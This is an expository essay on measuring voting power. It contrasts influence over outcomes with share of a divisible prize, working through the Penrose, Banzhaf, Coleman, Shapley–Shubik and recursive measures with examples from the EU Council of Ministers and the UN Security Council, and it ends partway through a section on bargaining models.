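# Influence over outcomes and share of the prize: two ways of measuring power, and which fits those who control AI

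## What influence and share of the prize mean

Voting power is the power that members of a committee, council, parliament or shareholders' meeting have through their right to vote. Researchers have been measuring it since the 1940s, mostly to learn how voting rules affect the people who vote under them, such as whether a small state has any power in a federal council or how much power a veto gives. Their measures rest on two different ideas of power. Hardly anyone distinguished the two for half a century, until Dan Felsenthal of the University of Haifa, Moshé Machover of King's College London and the mathematician William Zwicker gave them separate names in 1998.

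*Voting Power* (Napel 2017) describes a council of three whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. Suppose this council votes on a bill to spend £9 million on a flood barrier. Someone who lives by the river will care whether the bill passes, and will judge a member's power by influence, the ability to change that result. Someone who follows the money will notice that the members who pass the bill can steer the contracts to their own firms, and will judge a member's power by prize share, the portion of the £9 million that the member can expect.

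### Rules, weights and decisive voters

Three voters can split into a yes camp and a no camp in eight ways, and *n* voters in 2ⁿ. A decision rule determines whether a proposal passes under each split. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) require only three things of such a rule: a unanimous yes must pass the proposal, a unanimous no must defeat it, and a voter who switches from no to yes must never turn a passing proposal into a failing one. This scheme leaves out abstention, a simplification accepted in almost all of the literature.

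Most voting rules used in practice give each voter a weight, which is the number of votes he or she casts, and set a quota. A bill passes if the weights of the yes voters add up to the quota or more. Weights are a poor guide to power. In Napel's council, any two members can pass a bill but no member can pass one alone, so the member with 15 per cent needs exactly one ally, just like the member with 48. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a quota of 2 would describe the same rule. Napel also points out that some rules cannot be described by any list of weights, such as the way the House, the Senate, the Vice-President and the President of the United States jointly make federal law.

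A winning coalition is a set of voters who can pass a bill by all voting yes. The term comes from game theory and is too well established to avoid, but it misleads in two ways. It suggests an alliance when the voters may only happen to agree, and it excludes voters who defeat a bill by voting no, even though they have also won in the ordinary sense.

A voter is decisive in a given split if switching their vote would change the outcome. The member with 15 per cent is decisive whenever the other two disagree. A voter who is never decisive is called a dummy, and even a voter with a positive weight can be one. Luxembourg was a dummy in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and the quota was 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members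 in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

That conclusion about Luxembourg takes no account of its diplomats, allies or preferences. It concerns only what theorists call *a priori* power, the part of a voter's power that comes from the decision rule alone. The Council's 1995 rule gave its four largest members equal a priori power by giving them ten votes each, but their actual power remained as unequal as before. The standard versions of influence and prize share both measure a priori power.

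### Where the two notions part

Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker called influence I-power and share of the prize, or payoff, P-power. A voter's influence is his or her ability to change whether proposals pass or fail. A voter's prize share is the fraction of a fixed prize that he or she can expect when the winners divide it among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover add that under both notions, power is control over the outcome of a vote, but the two differ on what the outcome is. For influence, it is whether the bill passes, while for prize share, passing the bill is a step towards the real outcome, which is how much each voter gets.

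The two measures fit voters with different motives. Influence fits policy-seeking voters. A policy seeker on the flood council reads the bill, decides whether the barrier is a good idea and votes accordingly. She doesn't need to consider the decision rule or the other members' intentions, at least as long as voting takes no effort (a supporter who has to cross the country to vote for a doomed bill may well stay at home). Prize share fits office-seeking voters, who want to be among the winners whatever the bill contains. An office seeker has to think about the rule all the time, because it determines how much the others need her vote, and therefore what she can ask for in return.

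The gains also differ in kind. A flood barrier is a public good because it protects everyone behind it, including the member who voted against it and the thousands who had no vote. It may be worth a great deal to one member and nothing to another, and we can't learn which from the decision rule. The £9 million in contracts is a private good, a fixed sum of something like money that is available only if the bill passes. The winners can divide it as they please, and what one of them takes the others cannot have.

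Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, shows a problem with combining influence and share of the prize in one measure. He criticises the Public Good Index, which Manfred Holler proposed in 1982. In the story behind the index, passing a bill produces a public good that everyone could enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, yet only the members of a minimal winning coalition (one that would lose if any member left) may enjoy it. Machover asks why anyone would exclude others from such a good. He remarks that game theory assumes players are selfish, but not that they are spiteful. His objection seems right, at least as applied to this story, because winners have a reason to limit their number when they must divide a prize, but not when they can share a good without losing any of it.

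When people can divide a prize, the prospective winners have to bargain before the vote and reach a binding agreement on who will get what. A member whose vote they do not need can expect to be offered nothing, and will then have no reason to vote yes. Influence involves no such bargaining, since voters who like the bill end up on the same side without an agreement. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that this makes the two camps unequal when there is a prize, because the yes camp is a partnership and the no camp is whoever was left out of it, whereas for influence a yes and a no are votes of the same kind.

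Machover argues that prize share makes no sense as a measure of power where voting is secret, because nobody can check whether a partner kept the bargain or earned a share. Influence makes sense whether or not the vote is secret. The argument has at least one exception, since under a unanimity rule a bill that passes reveals how everyone voted, and the partners can divide the prize as they would after an open vote. It holds for most other rules, so anyone choosing between the two measures can start by checking whether the voting is secret.

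Influence and share of the prize also use different mathematics. The Penrose measure of a voter's influence is the probability that their vote would be decisive if every other voter tossed a fair coin, which takes only elementary probability to calculate. Share of the prize belongs to cooperative game theory, the study of players who can make binding deals and pay one another. It is usually estimated with the Shapley–Shubik index, which rests on axioms about what a reasonable division would look like because nobody has a convincing model of how more than two players actually bargain.

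Because of this origin, prize share applies only to some voting rules. Some parliaments, for example, let a minority of their members set up a commission of inquiry. Two separate groups could then each be large enough to win, but a single fixed prize cannot go to both. Influence can still be measured under such a rule by counting the splits in which a voter is decisive, as always.

The last contrast causes the most trouble in practice. Influence is a probability, so it is an absolute quantity that can be compared across different rules, while prize share is only relative. In the earlier example of the council of three, each member can expect a third of the prize, £3 million, by symmetry. Each is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so each has an influence of 1/2. If the council switches to unanimity, the expected share is still a third,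 but a member is decisive only when both of the others vote yes. That is one case in four, so everybody's influence drops to 1/4. Machover makes the same comparison for seven voters, where the drop is much steeper. A voter is decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the other six can vote under simple majority, but in only one under unanimity, while every voter's prize share is 1/7 under both rules.

He likens this to two populations with the same distribution of wealth, one of which is far richer than the other. The total amount of influence can be worked out from the voting rule alone, but the size of the prize depends on the bill. Nor should a voter always want more influence. A member who expects to be at odds with all the others ("the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", in Machover's phrase) will prefer unanimity, where she is rarely decisive but can always block.

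### How the two came to be confused

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who had studied mathematics, published the first scientific measure of voting power in 1946. The United Nations was new, and he wanted to know how to distribute votes fairly in an assembly of nations. He measured a voter's power as the amount by which their chance of ending up on the winning side exceeds one half. His paper used no game theory and did not involve a prize. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), the mainstream literature barely mentioned his name until the late 1990s.

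Researchers in the field dated its beginning to an article by a mathematician and an economist, Shapley and Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). It offered a way to assess the "division of power" in a legislature, partly to predict how much protection a proposed system would give to minority interests. That sounds like a question about influence, but the article applied a tool that Lloyd Shapley had built a year earlier to put a value on playing a cooperative game. Game theorists read that value as the payoff a player can expect. In 1962, Shapley wrote that when a legislature votes, "the acquisition of power is the payoff".

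Shapley and Shubik also claimed that any scheme for assigning power in a committee that disagrees with their index leads to contradiction. Felsenthal and Machover reject this because the proof Shapley and Shubik referred to covers all cooperative games and does not carry over to the narrower class that corresponds to voting rules. But most political scientists could not check this, and the claim helped persuade them that there was only one kind of power to measure.

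Even a careful reader can easily slip from one notion to the other, as William Riker did in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), an essay written to distinguish the definitions of power then in use. He classed the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence over the outcome. But a few pages earlier he had explained that a voter would want to be the one who completes a winning coalition presumably because that voter "can control the form or distribution of the winnings". He found four distinct meanings of power in the five definitions he compared, but did not notice that the Shapley–Shubik definition combined two, influence over the outcome and share of the prize.

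In 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's approach. The Supreme Court had ruled that citizens' votes should carry equal worth as far as possible, and Banzhaf doubted that weighted voting in legislatures could achieve this. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the result. He rejected Shapley and Shubik's index because he thought it unreasonable to model legislators as players who maximise "expected winnings". If he had kept to this objection, influence and share of the prize might have been recognised as separate notions then. Instead he wrote in 1966 that his measure substantially agreed with the accepted one. His followers then rescaled his counts so that they add up to 1 across all voters. The result, the Banzhaf index, looks like a set of shares in a fixed total, and people began to treat it as one.

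In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman objected to measuring power by share of the prize, because most collective decisions produce no spoils for the winners to divide. The group decides whether to take some action, and the winners cannot reallocate the action's consequences at will. He concluded that power should be measured by control over "the action of the collectivity". In a footnote that Felsenthal and Machover quote, he allowed an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, since a winning candidate has spoils to hand out to the delegations that backed him. Coleman thought such cases were unusual, but share of the prize can still be a suitable measure when they occur.

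Coleman had already proposed an alternative in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). It measured a member's power to initiate action, a member's power to prevent it, and the power of the whole body to act. By the last measure, the UN Security Council had almost no power to act from the start, and enlarging it reduced that power further. Shares of power cannot show this, because they add up to 1 however little the body can act. Yet most readers concluded that Coleman had found nothing new once they learned that his measures for individual members, when rescaled, give the same figures as the Banzhaf index.

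Confusing influence with a share of the prize has led to mistaken criticism of power indices. In 1999 Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected to their use for the EU's Council of Ministers, citing its four Mediterranean members. On the Banzhaf index the four had 0.112, 0.092, 0.059 and 0.059 when they voted separately, 0.322 in all, but would have only 0.247 as a bloc. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why governments would ever form a bloc that lost them power. But the figures measure each member's influence relative to the others'. The objection would hold if they were shares of a prize, because nobody joins a partnership that shrinks the joint takings. Felsenthal and Machover worked out the absolute figures. The bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, well above what any of the four had alone and above even the sum of their separate probabilities, 0.325 (though that sum means little,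 since two countries can be decisive in the same vote). The bloc therefore gains influence, and its share of the total falls only because other members gain as well.

Felsenthal and Machover had made the same mistake in a 1995 paper, as Machover admits. The new names introduced in 1998 did not end the confusion at once. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (2006), a retrospective note with the same title as the article it honours, describes the Shapley–Shubik index in terms of influence, as the likelihood that an individual will be pivotal. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), which generalises the idea of a decisive voter, still uses the distinction to classify its own measure as one of influence, separate from the voter's welfare.

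Both notions assume that the people whose power they measure are voters. On the flood council, that leaves out some of the people with the most at stake. A landowner's property behind the barrier may double in value. The contractor who builds the barrier may receive more of the £9 million than any member's friends. A company may control the AI systems needed to run the barrier's gates, and so be able to charge what it likes. None of them has a vote, so none can be decisive or belong to a winning coalition that divides the prize. By the standard measures, each has no influence and no share of the prize. Does someone who gains from a decision without having a vote have power over it, and if so, which of the two notions, if either, can measure that power?

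## How to calculate a voter's influence

The Penrose measure ψ of a voter's influence is a fraction that anyone can work out by counting. List every way in which the voters can split into yes and no, count the splits in which the voter is decisive, and divide by the total number of splits. Leaving the voter out of the list halves the work. The other *n* − 1 voters can split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and for each of these we only need to ask whether the bill would pass with our voter's yes and fail with our voter's no. Napel gives the formula:

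ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a group of other voters who vote yes, and the sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. v equals 1 if a group has enough votes to pass a bill and 0 if it doesn't. So the bracket equals 1 when the bill passes only if voter *i* also votes yes, and 0 when voter *i*'s vote makes no difference.

### The Council of Ministers in 1958

Felsenthal and Machover illustrate the calculation with the 1958 Council, in which Luxembourg was a dummy. The weights were 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the quota was 12.

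France's 4 votes decide the outcome when the other yes voters have between 8 and 11 votes. With fewer than 8, the bill fails even if France supports it, and with 12 or more it passes anyway. The other five members can split in 32 ways. If Germany and Italy both vote yes, they have 8 votes, and France is decisive unless Belgium and the Netherlands both join them, which gives 6 splits. If only one of Germany and Italy votes yes, France is decisive only when Belgium and the Netherlands both vote yes. Luxembourg can vote either way, so this adds 4 splits. If Germany and Italy both vote no, the other three have at most 5 votes, so France is never decisive. France is therefore decisive in 10 of the 32 splits, and its ψ is 5/16.

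Belgium's vote decides the outcome only when the other yes voters have 10 or 11 votes. This happens when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large members vote yes, with or without Luxembourg. That covers 6 of the 32 possible splits, so Belgium's ψ is 3/16. Luxembourg's is 0. France had twice as many votes as Belgium but less than twice the influence.

The same procedure works for voting rules that can't be described by a list of weights. For most bills, today's Council requires yes votes from 55 per cent of the member states, and those states must contain 65 per cent of the EU's population. Both conditions must be checked for each split, and 27 members can split in about 134 million ways, too many to check by hand. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, used a software package that stores the rule as a compact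 diagram and calculates each member's influence from it.

### Success and luck

Penrose began with success, getting the outcome one voted for, and took it that more powerful voters succeed more often. Call the proportion of splits in which a voter succeeds *r*. Felsenthal and Machover give the figures for 1958, here set beside the number of splits in which each member is decisive:

| Member | Votes | Decisive, out of 64 splits | Successful, out of 64 splits | *r* | ψ |
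|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 each | 20 | 42 | 21/32 | 5/16 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 12 | 38 | 19/32 | 3/16 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 32 | 1/2 | 0 |

Luxembourg succeeded half the time without being able to change anything. Anyone who took *r* as a measure of power would conclude that Luxembourg had about three quarters as much of it as France. The trouble is that *r* mixes influence with luck, and Penrose removed the luck with a simple identity:

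ψ = 2*r* − 1

Penrose's identity follows from separating the splits in which a voter is decisive from the rest. A decisive voter always succeeds, because the outcome follows their vote. In the other splits the outcome is the same whichever way they vote, so a voter who votes at random matches it half the time. France is decisive in 20 splits and succeeds in half of the other 44, for a total of 42. In general *r* = ψ + (1 − ψ)/2, which rearranges to Penrose's identity. ψ is 0 for a dummy and 1 for a dictator, whose vote always decides the outcome.

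The second half of that argument relies on the assumption that votes are coin flips. If a voter tends to want what the others want, they will succeed in more than half of the splits they cannot affect, and the identity fails.

### Power to block and power to initiate

A voter can be decisive by stopping a bill that would otherwise have passed or by passing one that would otherwise have failed. ψ combines the two cases, and Coleman's measures separate them. The power to prevent action is the probability that a voter is decisive given that the bill passes, and the power to initiate action is the same probability given that it fails.

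In the 1958 Council, only 14 of the 64 splits pass a bill. France is decisive in 10 of those 14, so its power to prevent is 5/7. It is also decisive in 10 of the 50 splits that defeat a bill, so its power to initiate is 1/5. Belgium's figures are 3/7 and 3/25. Both countries were much better able to block a proposal than to get one passed, which is hard to guess from their ψ values, 5/16 for France and 3/16 for Belgium.

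Coleman's third measure, the power of the whole body to act, is the proportion of splits that pass a bill, here 14/64 or about 22 per cent. Felsenthal and Machover show that if A is the power to act, ψ equals 2A times the power to prevent, and also 2(1 − A) times the power to initiate. When A is exactly one half, as it is under simple majority with an odd number of equal voters, a voter's two powers are equal, so measuring them separately adds no information. The further A falls below one half, the larger a voter's power to prevent becomes relative to their power to initiate.

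The UN Security Council is an extreme case. If we ignore abstention, a resolution needs yes votes from nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent members. (Abstention matters a good deal in practice, since a permanent member can abstain without vetoing.) Only 848 of the 32,768 possible splits pass a resolution, about 2.6 per cent. A permanent member's ψ is therefore 0.05, which seems low for a country with a veto. But its power to prevent is 1, the maximum, while its power to initiate is less than 0.03. Anyone assessing a body whose members care more about blocking decisions than passing them should report Coleman's two figures as well as ψ.

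### Comparing influence under different rules

The Banzhaf index β is a voter's ψ divided by the sum of all voters' ψ. In the 1958 Council the sum is 21/16, so France has a β of 5/21, Belgium 3/21 and Luxembourg 0. The ratio between France and Belgium is still 5 to 3, so β is suitable for comparing voters under one rule. It is unreliable for comparing two rules, because dividing by the total hides any change in the total. For example, each member of the council of three has a β of 1/3 under both unanimity and simple majority, although ψ is twice as large under majority.

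β can even move in the wrong direction. When Spain and Portugal joined what is now the EU in 1986, Ireland's β rose from 0.041 to 0.046, but its ψ fell from 0.0508 to 0.0498. Ireland had lost influence, as had every other existing member, and its share went up only because most of the others had lost more.

*I-Power and P-Power*, by Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, gives a more striking example. Five committee members have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a bill needs 9. The first member is decisive in 9 of the 16 ways the others can split, the second in 7, and each of the small members in 1, so the first member's ψ is 9/16 and her β is 9/19. Now suppose she always leaves one of her six votes unused while the quota stays at 9. She can no longer pass a bill with only the three small members, so her ψ drops to 8/16. The small members become dummies, because each is decisive only when the other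 votes for a bill total eight, and no combination now gives that total. The second member's ψ rises to 8/16. The first two members now share all the influence equally, so the first member's β rises from 9/19 to 1/2, which on its own would suggest that she gained power by giving up a vote.

Turnovec and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the relative figure without the absolute one, and complain that many published studies do. Some still do, including one by Kovács and colleagues, which reports that the smallest EU members would gain power if six Western Balkan countries joined, and so may have an interest in supporting enlargement. Its influence figures are all relative (β). They show that the smallest states would hold a larger share of the total, but not whether Malta, for example, would be decisive more often than it is now. A rough check suggests that it might not. If the Council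 counted only states and ignored population, a member would be decisive with probability 0.144 in today's Council of 27, where 15 must agree, and with probability 0.110 in a Council of 33, where 19 must. The population condition could change this result, so settling the question would require absolute figures for the full rule.

The same worry is more serious for *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which defines both the absolute and the normalised index for the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors, then uses the normalised one to measure voting power. Raising or lowering a threshold often mainly changes how easily the body can act at all, and normalising removes that effect from the measure.

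A newer measure of the concentration of power has the same limitation. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) states that nine voters have the same concentration of power under unanimity as under simple majority, and leaves a formal measure of the difference to future research. Older measures already capture much of this difference. Each voter's ψ is 70/256 under simple majority and 1/256 under unanimity, and Coleman's power to act is 1/2 under simple majority and 1/512 under unanimity.

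### Adding up the influence of several voters

Adding up several voters' values of ψ does not, in general, give their joint influence. In 1958 France, Germany and Belgium had values of 0.3125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, which add up to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, they would have been a single voter with 10 votes, facing Italy with 4, the Netherlands with 2 and Luxembourg with 1. This bloc would have been decisive whenever the others supplied at least 2 votes, which happens in 6 of the 8 ways they can split, so its ψ would have been 0.75.

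The gap has two causes. France and Germany can both be decisive in the same split, so adding their probabilities counts that split twice. Forming a bloc also changes the game, because ψ assumes that each voter flips a separate coin, whereas members of a bloc share one. This second effect can benefit the members, as it did for the four Mediterranean countries. The only safe way to find a bloc's influence is to write down the new rule, with the bloc as one voter, and count again.

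As Turnovec and colleagues point out, the sum of the voters' probabilities of being decisive is the average number of decisive voters per split. For the six members of the 1958 Council, the sum is 1.3125. It can exceed 1, unlike a probability, because some splits have several decisive voters, though others have none.

Adding β figures is worse because it combines this mistake with the one about rescaling. Kovács and colleagues' figures for the present Council give Germany a β of 12.21 per cent and France 10.08. These add up to 22.29, but the two countries would have only 18.35 if they always voted together. As with the Mediterranean bloc, the lower figure doesn't mean that the partnership reduces their influence. Felsenthal and Machover add that a bloc is a lasting merger, whereas a coalition in the game-theoretic sense is a deal for a single vote. Countries that would never merge their votes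 permanently may still agree to pass a particular bill together.

### What the coin flips stand for

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, observe that people often take power indices for purely mathematical definitions, though they depend on a statistical model of how people vote. The model for ψ treats every split as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Nobody believes that ministers vote this way, but Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman all defended the model by appealing to the principle of insufficient reason, which says that we should give possibilities equal probability if we know nothing that favours one over another.

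Max Albert objected that this principle had been discredited since the nineteenth century, and that the Penrose measure therefore fails too. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the principle leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities, while a vote among *n* people has exactly 2ⁿ possible splits. Their reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that the splits are equally likely, and they don't claim that they are.

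A more common complaint is that figures calculated this way are useless. Garrett and Tsebelis, and the Swedish practitioner Axel Moberg, argued that they leave out everything that matters in the EU, such as what governments want, how the Commission frames proposals, and the long negotiations that usually produce a consensus before anyone votes. Felsenthal and Machover accept that a priori power doesn't show how much power known voters actually have on a known issue. They compare it to equality before the law, which is worth having and checking even though it doesn't make people equally successful. Someone who designs a voting rule has to know how much power the rule itself gives each member, and to find that out they have to set aside what is known about the present members. On consensus, Felsenthal and Machover reply that governments negotiate with the formal rule in mind, so the talks amount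 to a series of informal straw polls under it.

They also describe two uses of a priori figures for people who care about actual power. The figures can serve as a benchmark to compare with a richer model, to see how much difference alliances and preferences make. They can also serve as a long-run forecast, because the issues and alliances will change over decades in ways nobody can foresee.

The evidence against that last use is the strongest. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections. Under the model, the probability that one citizen's vote is decisive is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the electorate, so it should be ten times smaller in an electorate a hundred times larger. Penrose had derived a rule of fairness from this. If delegates represent populations of different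 sizes in a council, each delegate's ψ should be proportional to the square root of the population, because a citizen's influence at home falls more slowly than the population grows. Gelman and colleagues found that the probability of a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate itself, so it would be about a hundred times smaller in the same comparison. They conclude that giving each jurisdiction votes in proportion to its population is basically fair, and that square-root weights give too little influence to the citizens of large jurisdictions.

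If a million people voted by tossing coins, as the model assumes, the result would typically fall within about a tenth of a percentage point of a tie. Real elections of that size are seldom so close, because what influences one voter, such as a recession or an unpopular candidate, influences many others too.

Felsenthal and Machover defend the long-run forecast as the best estimate available when there is no information, but there is information about mass electorates, and it consistently contradicts the forecast. Their case for using a priori figures to design voting rules still holds, at least for someone who wants to know what a rule provides and is content to leave out voters' behaviour. The objection is also weaker for a small council, where the aim is to compare the members under its own rule. In that case, the coin flips give every possible split of the votes the same weight. The results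 should be labelled "a priori" wherever they appear.

Experimental evidence supports this narrower reading. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, subjects who controlled blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the blocks' power, while other indices and the raw number of votes did not. But the design removed most of the factors that critics accuse the indices of ignoring, so we can't infer from the result how well the indices work when those factors are present.

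### Counting more than decisive votes

ψ applies only to a choice between yes and no. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* offers an extension to decisions with more possible outcomes, by counting how many outcomes a person could bring about given what everyone else does. In a yes-or-no vote a decisive voter can bring about two and any other voter only one, so the expected count is simply 1 plus the probability of being decisive.

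Arash Abizadeh raises a more basic challenge in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* He considers a council of three in which a bill passes if Party 1 and at least one other party vote yes. Party 1 has a ψ of 3/4 and the others have 1/4 each. When all three vote no, none of them is decisive, because the bill would still fail if any one of them switched. This combination of votes therefore adds nothing to anyone's ψ, even though the bill failed because of how they voted. Abizadeh compares them to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither made the difference, because the other's bullet would have been enough, but both took part in the killing.

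In *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2024) give such voters partial credit. For each split, a decisive voter scores 1 and a voter on the losing side scores 0. For a voter who won without being decisive, the method switches voters from the winning side to the losing side one at a time, in random order, skipping any switch that would change the outcome, until every voter left on the winning side is decisive. The voter's score is the probability of being among those left. The recursive measure is the average of the voter's scores over all the splits.

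When all three parties vote no, this process can end in two ways. If Party 1 switches first, which happens one time in three, Parties 2 and 3 are left blocking the bill together. Otherwise, Party 1 ends up blocking it alone. So Party 1 scores 2/3 and the others score 1/3 each. Averaged over all eight splits, Party 1 scores 5/6, compared with its ψ of 3/4, and each of the others scores about 0.35, compared with a ψ of 0.25.

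The two measures differ much more when we look at how people really vote instead of assuming coin flips. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters always outvote the other 40 under simple majority. No single vote is ever decisive, so all 100 voters score zero on a count of decisive votes. Under the recursive measure, each member of the majority scores 51/60, or 0.85, for every bill the majority passes, and each member of the minority scores zero. Abizadeh considers this a major advantage of the recursive measure, because it explains how members of a permanent minority can have less power than others even though everyone's vote has the same formal weight.

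The recursive measure also does better on formal tests. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out five conditions on how a measure should treat voters who can block a bill. The Penrose measure fails four, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and the recursive measure meets all five. How much this matters depends on whether one finds the conditions compelling, and the recursive measure's own proponents proposed them.

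The drawback of the recursive measure is that its meaning is less straightforward. ψ is the probability of being able to change the result, while the recursive measure is, as *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* explains, an expected degree of efficacy. A member of the 60 who gets 0.85 could have stayed at home every time without changing any result. That score may fairly reflect who brought the laws about, and it suits questions of responsibility or of equality between groups. But ψ is still the right figure for someone deciding whether to lobby that voter or buy the vote, because they need to know how often it could change the outcome.

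## How to estimate a voter's share of the prize

A member of the flood council can't estimate her share of the £9 million in contracts by counting splits, because the decision rule determines which groups could take the money but not which of them will form or how the winners will divide it. Every estimate of prize share therefore needs an assumption about bargaining. The estimates in use are based on different assumptions, and for some voters the results differ greatly.

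### The Shapley value and the Shapley–Shubik index

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley set four conditions for players' payoffs, rather than modeling how the players bargain, and proved that only one formula satisfies them all. The payoffs must add up to what all the players can earn together. Players in interchangeable positions must get the same, and a player who adds nothing to any group must get nothing. If the same people play two games, each player's payoff from the two together must be the sum of their payoffs from each.

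The result is the Shapley value. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees*, give the formula:

Shᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum runs over all groups S that contain player *i*. The group has *s* players and the game has *n*, v(S) is what the group can earn on its own, and *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1.

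In the Shapley–Shubik index φ, a group's "earnings" are 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it can't. The second bracket then equals 1 exactly when voter *i* is decisive in the group. So φ counts the same cases as the Penrose measure ψ, but the weight of each case depends on the size of the group, whereas ψ weights all cases equally.

The 1958 Council shows how much difference this makes. Luxembourg is never decisive, so we can leave it out and set *n* to 5. Each case with a winning group of three gets a weight of 2! × 2!/5!, or 1/30, and each case with a winning group of four gets 3! × 1!/5!, or 1/20. France is decisive in one group of three (with Germany and Italy) and in four groups of four, so its φ is 1/30 + 4/20 = 14/60. Belgium is decisive only in the three groups of four that contain the Netherlands and two of the large states, so its φ is 3/20, or 9/60.

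The Banzhaf figures are 5/21 for France and 3/21 for Belgium. Both indices give Luxembourg 0, France a little under a quarter, and Belgium about a seventh. Someone who had seen only figures like these could easily mistake the two indices for measures of the same thing.

They can be much further apart. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, one investor holds 400, each of 600 other people holds one, and decisions need a simple majority. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, about 300 of the small shareholders will vote yes, and the large investor's 400 votes will decide the outcome almost every time. His ψ and β are both almost 1, but his φ is 400/601, about two thirds.

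### A queue that nobody stands in

The quickest way to get that last figure is to imagine the shareholders joining a queue in random order. The pivot is the shareholder who turns the queue from a losing group into a winning one by joining it. A voter's φ is the share of possible orders in which that voter is the pivot. The large investor is the pivot if between 101 and 500 small shareholders are ahead of him, which covers 400 of the 601 equally likely places he could occupy.

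The queue is a convenient way to do the sum. Shapley's proof needs only his conditions, so it doesn't depend on whether coalitions really form this way. People often take the queue for an account of how they do, and Felsenthal and Machover include this idea in a list of "familiar statements" at the start of their paper on the myths of voting power. It would be a very strange account of bargaining. The pivot would collect the entire prize, and the people who joined earlier would get nothing, although the bill could not pass without them. Nobody would agree to join early on those terms. The queue also makes every order equally likely, even if some partners demand a lot or are unwelcome.

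The queue also makes φ look like a measure of influence, since a pivot sounds like a decisive voter. In 1977 Philip Straffin found a way to read it as one. Suppose all voters say yes with the same probability *p*, and *p* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then the average probability that a particular set of *s* − 1 other voters say yes and the remaining *n* − *s* say no is (*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)!/*n*!. This is the weight in Shapley's formula, so under this model φ is the probability of being decisive. Felsenthal and Machover accept the mathematics but object that the result isn't truly a priori, because it assumes in effect that voters behave like clones.

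The last of Shapley's conditions is a poor fit for voting. It requires adding games together, and the sum of two voting rules isn't a voting rule, because a group that wins under both would score 2. Shapley and Shubik's claim that theirs was the only consistent index therefore failed. Pradeep Dubey repaired the proof in 1975 by replacing that condition with another, now called transfer. It applies when an amendment stops a single group from winning, and that group had needed all its members to win. The resulting change in each voter's share must not depend on the rest of the rule. Felsenthal and Machover find this "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power.

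An example in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index* (Montero, 2004) shows why one might agree with them. Five voters have 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 votes and need 5 to win. The voter with 3 can win with either of the voters with 2, or with both of the voters with 1. If an amendment rules out that last combination, each of its three members loses 2/60 of the prize according to φ. But the voter with 3 still has two other ways to win, while each voter with 1 can now win only with the help of a voter with 2, so it is hard to believe that all three would lose the same amount in real bargaining.

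Montero discusses another of Straffin's cases, in which influence and prize share rank two voters in opposite order. A bill must pass two chambers. The first has four members with one vote each and needs two yes votes, while the second has members with 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and needs three. A member of the first chamber is decisive with probability 0.188, compared with 0.172 for a one-vote member of the second. But on the Shapley–Shubik index, the member of the first chamber can expect 0.093 of a prize, compared with 0.105 for the one-vote member of the second. So even a simple ranking of two voters can depend on which kind of power is being measured.

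### Why no division is safe

The council of three shows why bargaining is so hard to model. Suppose two members agree to take £4.5 million each. The third, who would get nothing, can offer one of them £5 million and keep £4 million. The member now left out can then make a new offer. No division ends the bargaining, because under any division some pair of members has £6 million or less between them, and that pair could take all £9 million.

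When only two members need each other's agreement, no third person can break up their deal. This helps to explain why Felsenthal and Machover find no convincing general theory of bargaining among more than two people. The problem doesn't show up in the council of three because its members are interchangeable and can expect the same share whatever deals they make. We need to know how voters bargain only when they hold different positions.

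### Paying for votes

The model political scientists use most is one that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A lottery picks one member to propose a division of the prize. If enough members accept, they divide the money that way. Otherwise, the lottery picks again. A sensible proposer buys the cheapest votes that will pass the proposal and keeps the rest of the money. On the council of three, each member expects £3 million if the talks continue, so a proposer gives one colleague £3 million and the other nothing, and keeps £6 million.

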